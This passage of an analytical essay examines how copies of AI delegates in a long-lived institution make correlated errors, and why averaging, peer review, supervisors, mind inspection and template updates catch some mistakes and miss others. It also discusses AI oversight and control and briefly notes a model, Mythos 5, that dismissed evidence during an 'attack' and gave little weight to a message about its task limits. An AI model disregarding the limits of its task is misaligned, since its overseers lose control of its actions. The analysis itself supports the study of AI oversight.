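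On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose with model size. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

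Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. This matches the formula for ρ, because copies of one model share its bias. So if longer reasoning makes errors more scattered, voting should help most with decisions that need long reasoning. The same effect might also partly explain why copies made such similar errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, where the models could not reason at length.

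Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* objected that variance's share of the error doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Suppose one system has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 99, while another has 0.5 of each. Variance makes up 99 per cent of the first system's error and half of the second's, but the first still has the larger bias. The measure also treats a wrong exam answer and a wrong order to an army alike. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of wrong goals. In their example, the AI running a nuclear plant is distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

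Question difficulty could also explain the trend. Harder questions cause more mistakes of every kind, but there is no reason to expect wrong goals to increase at the same rate, so the share of error due to variance would rise anyway. Comparing attempts at the same question does not fully answer this objection. A long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, and in that case the extra scatter would come from the question rather than from how the model reasons.

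Bias can come from an honest mistake that every copy makes. Hägele and colleagues associate it with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned something false. In the loss model, bias corresponds to *b* + *m*, where *b* is the pull of the delegate's own aims and *m* is its constant misreading. Verifying goals would remove *b*, but *m* would remain in every copy, and averaging across copies would not reduce it.

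### Mistakes that nobody notices

A loyal delegate would normally have no reason to hide a mistake, but it cannot report one it has not noticed. An institution could instead call in a supervisor whenever its delegates disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studies systems that send such cases to a human, and points out that nobody reviews a wrong answer if the agents agree on it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a test of three such agents in which 57 per cent of the errors occurred while they agreed. They were wrong together about 3.5 times as often as independent agents would have been. The agents were simple statistical programs that each used a different method, so the result may not apply to copies of a language model.

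Checking every decision would avoid this problem, but the supervisor might make the same mistake as the delegate. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

Reviewers can still be useful. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that having a panel of AI agents review another agent's code reduced the rate of security flaws by up to half. But once the panel had approved the code, it missed flaws that the programming agent later put back in. Several different models shared many of these blind spots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that one agent may accept another's wrong output and build on it, so one error can spread through the whole system.

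Supervisors in the lock-in proposal would have less experience of the task than the delegates they watch, which could help them catch mistakes. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that the original had dismissed during its attack. This suggests that a newly reset copy can sometimes catch an error that arose during a task, though it is less likely to catch one that was in the template from the start.

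Reading a delegate's beliefs would help too, but less than reading its goals. An inspector can check a goal by comparing it with what the ruler wants, which the ruler can state, but checking a belief about the world requires knowing something about the world. An inspector who reads a general's mind and finds the belief that a mountain pass is empty still has to send someone to see whether it is.

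How much this matters depends on the error. The ruler can correct a delegate who has misread an instruction, because the ruler knows what the instruction meant. Krenz could have stopped Schabowski's mistake if he had been able to see that Schabowski thought the travel rules took effect at once. If the delegate's information is out of date, the inspector needs a newer report, though it may be enough to see that the belief rests on last year's register. If the delegate's judgment is poor, the inspector can follow the reasoning, but an inspector that thinks the same way will probably find it convincing.

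Inspection would also let an institution compare the beliefs of many delegates. If one believes the granaries are full and another has just seen them empty, the comparison would reveal the contradiction even if neither had thought to mention the granaries. Human rulers have never been able to search their officials' minds this way. But comparing delegates' beliefs cannot reveal a false belief that they all share.

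### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An institution that takes too much grain in tax can return it, but this corrects the mistake only if the villagers are still alive. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again. A ruler can ask 30 copies whether to start a war and count their votes, but cannot fight the war 30 times and average the results.

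The lock-in paper proposes keeping copies of everything important all over the Earth, which is a strong answer to threats to the institution's own survival. The regime would survive even if a delegate burned down a depot or lost a province.

Delegates are less able to correct one another if they all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose the institution sends all its power stations a faulty instruction that will destroy their generators on the coldest day of the year. Having stations on every continent would not help much if they all followed it. The institution could test the instruction on a few stations first. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a similar precaution for information that might change delegates' goals. Such a trial would catch most faults that appear quickly, but this one might stay hidden until winter, when every station already had the instruction.

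The other proposed safeguard is to choose an option that is poor but certain not to be catastrophic. This requires the institution to know which options are safe. If it closed its ports to keep out a disease that turned out to be mild, it might starve an island that depended on imported food. The safeguard is most useful when the institution knows it is uncertain, but a shared false belief may leave every delegate confident.

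A regime meant to last millions of years can make very few irreversible mistakes. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving its own mistakes for a million years, it would need to keep the annual risk of a fatal mistake below about one in ten million. If it made 1,000 important decisions a year, the risk from each would have to stay below about one in ten billion.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the institution learns. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake starts at one in 1,000 a year and falls by 1 per cent every year. Over an unlimited time, the yearly risks add up to about 10 per cent, so the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of never making a fatal mistake. If the risk stayed at one in 1,000, the regime would last 1,000 years on average.

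### Putting the lesson back

A reset delegate forgets its mistake, so it will repeat it in the same situation unless the institution teaches it otherwise. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that constantly resetting every system would prevent competent action. It suggests finding the smallest change that would give a trusted system a new fact or skill, then testing the changed system thoroughly before using it.

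At best, an AI institution could learn from its mistakes far better than human institutions do. A treasury that discovers a common error has to retrain thousands of clerks, some of whom will forget the training or retire. An AI institution could change the template once, and every delegate would have the correction after its next reset.

But testing takes time. If 10,000 delegates each do one task a day and make a certain mistake once in 100 tasks, they will make it 100 times a day, or 3,000 times during thirty days of testing. A written warning would be quicker, and delegates could read it after each reset, but a few steps later they might give it too little weight, as Mythos 5 often did with the message about the limits of its task.

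The institution also has to draw the right lesson from the mistakes it finds. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried to correct their models using questions with known answers. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and most of their estimates were too high on average. The researchers fitted a simple correction to nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. It removed the general tendency to guess too high but left the particular mistakes on each question almost unchanged, so the error of a single agent fell by a median of only 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not use the answers to some questions to predict which way a model would be wrong on others.

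Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. Historians still disagree about what caused China's famine, even though they can compare records from many provinces. An institution that had suffered only one such famine might wrongly blame the weather and teach every delegate to store more grain, when the real cause was that it set quotas based on old harvests. The false lesson would enter the template, and after the next reset every copy would believe it.
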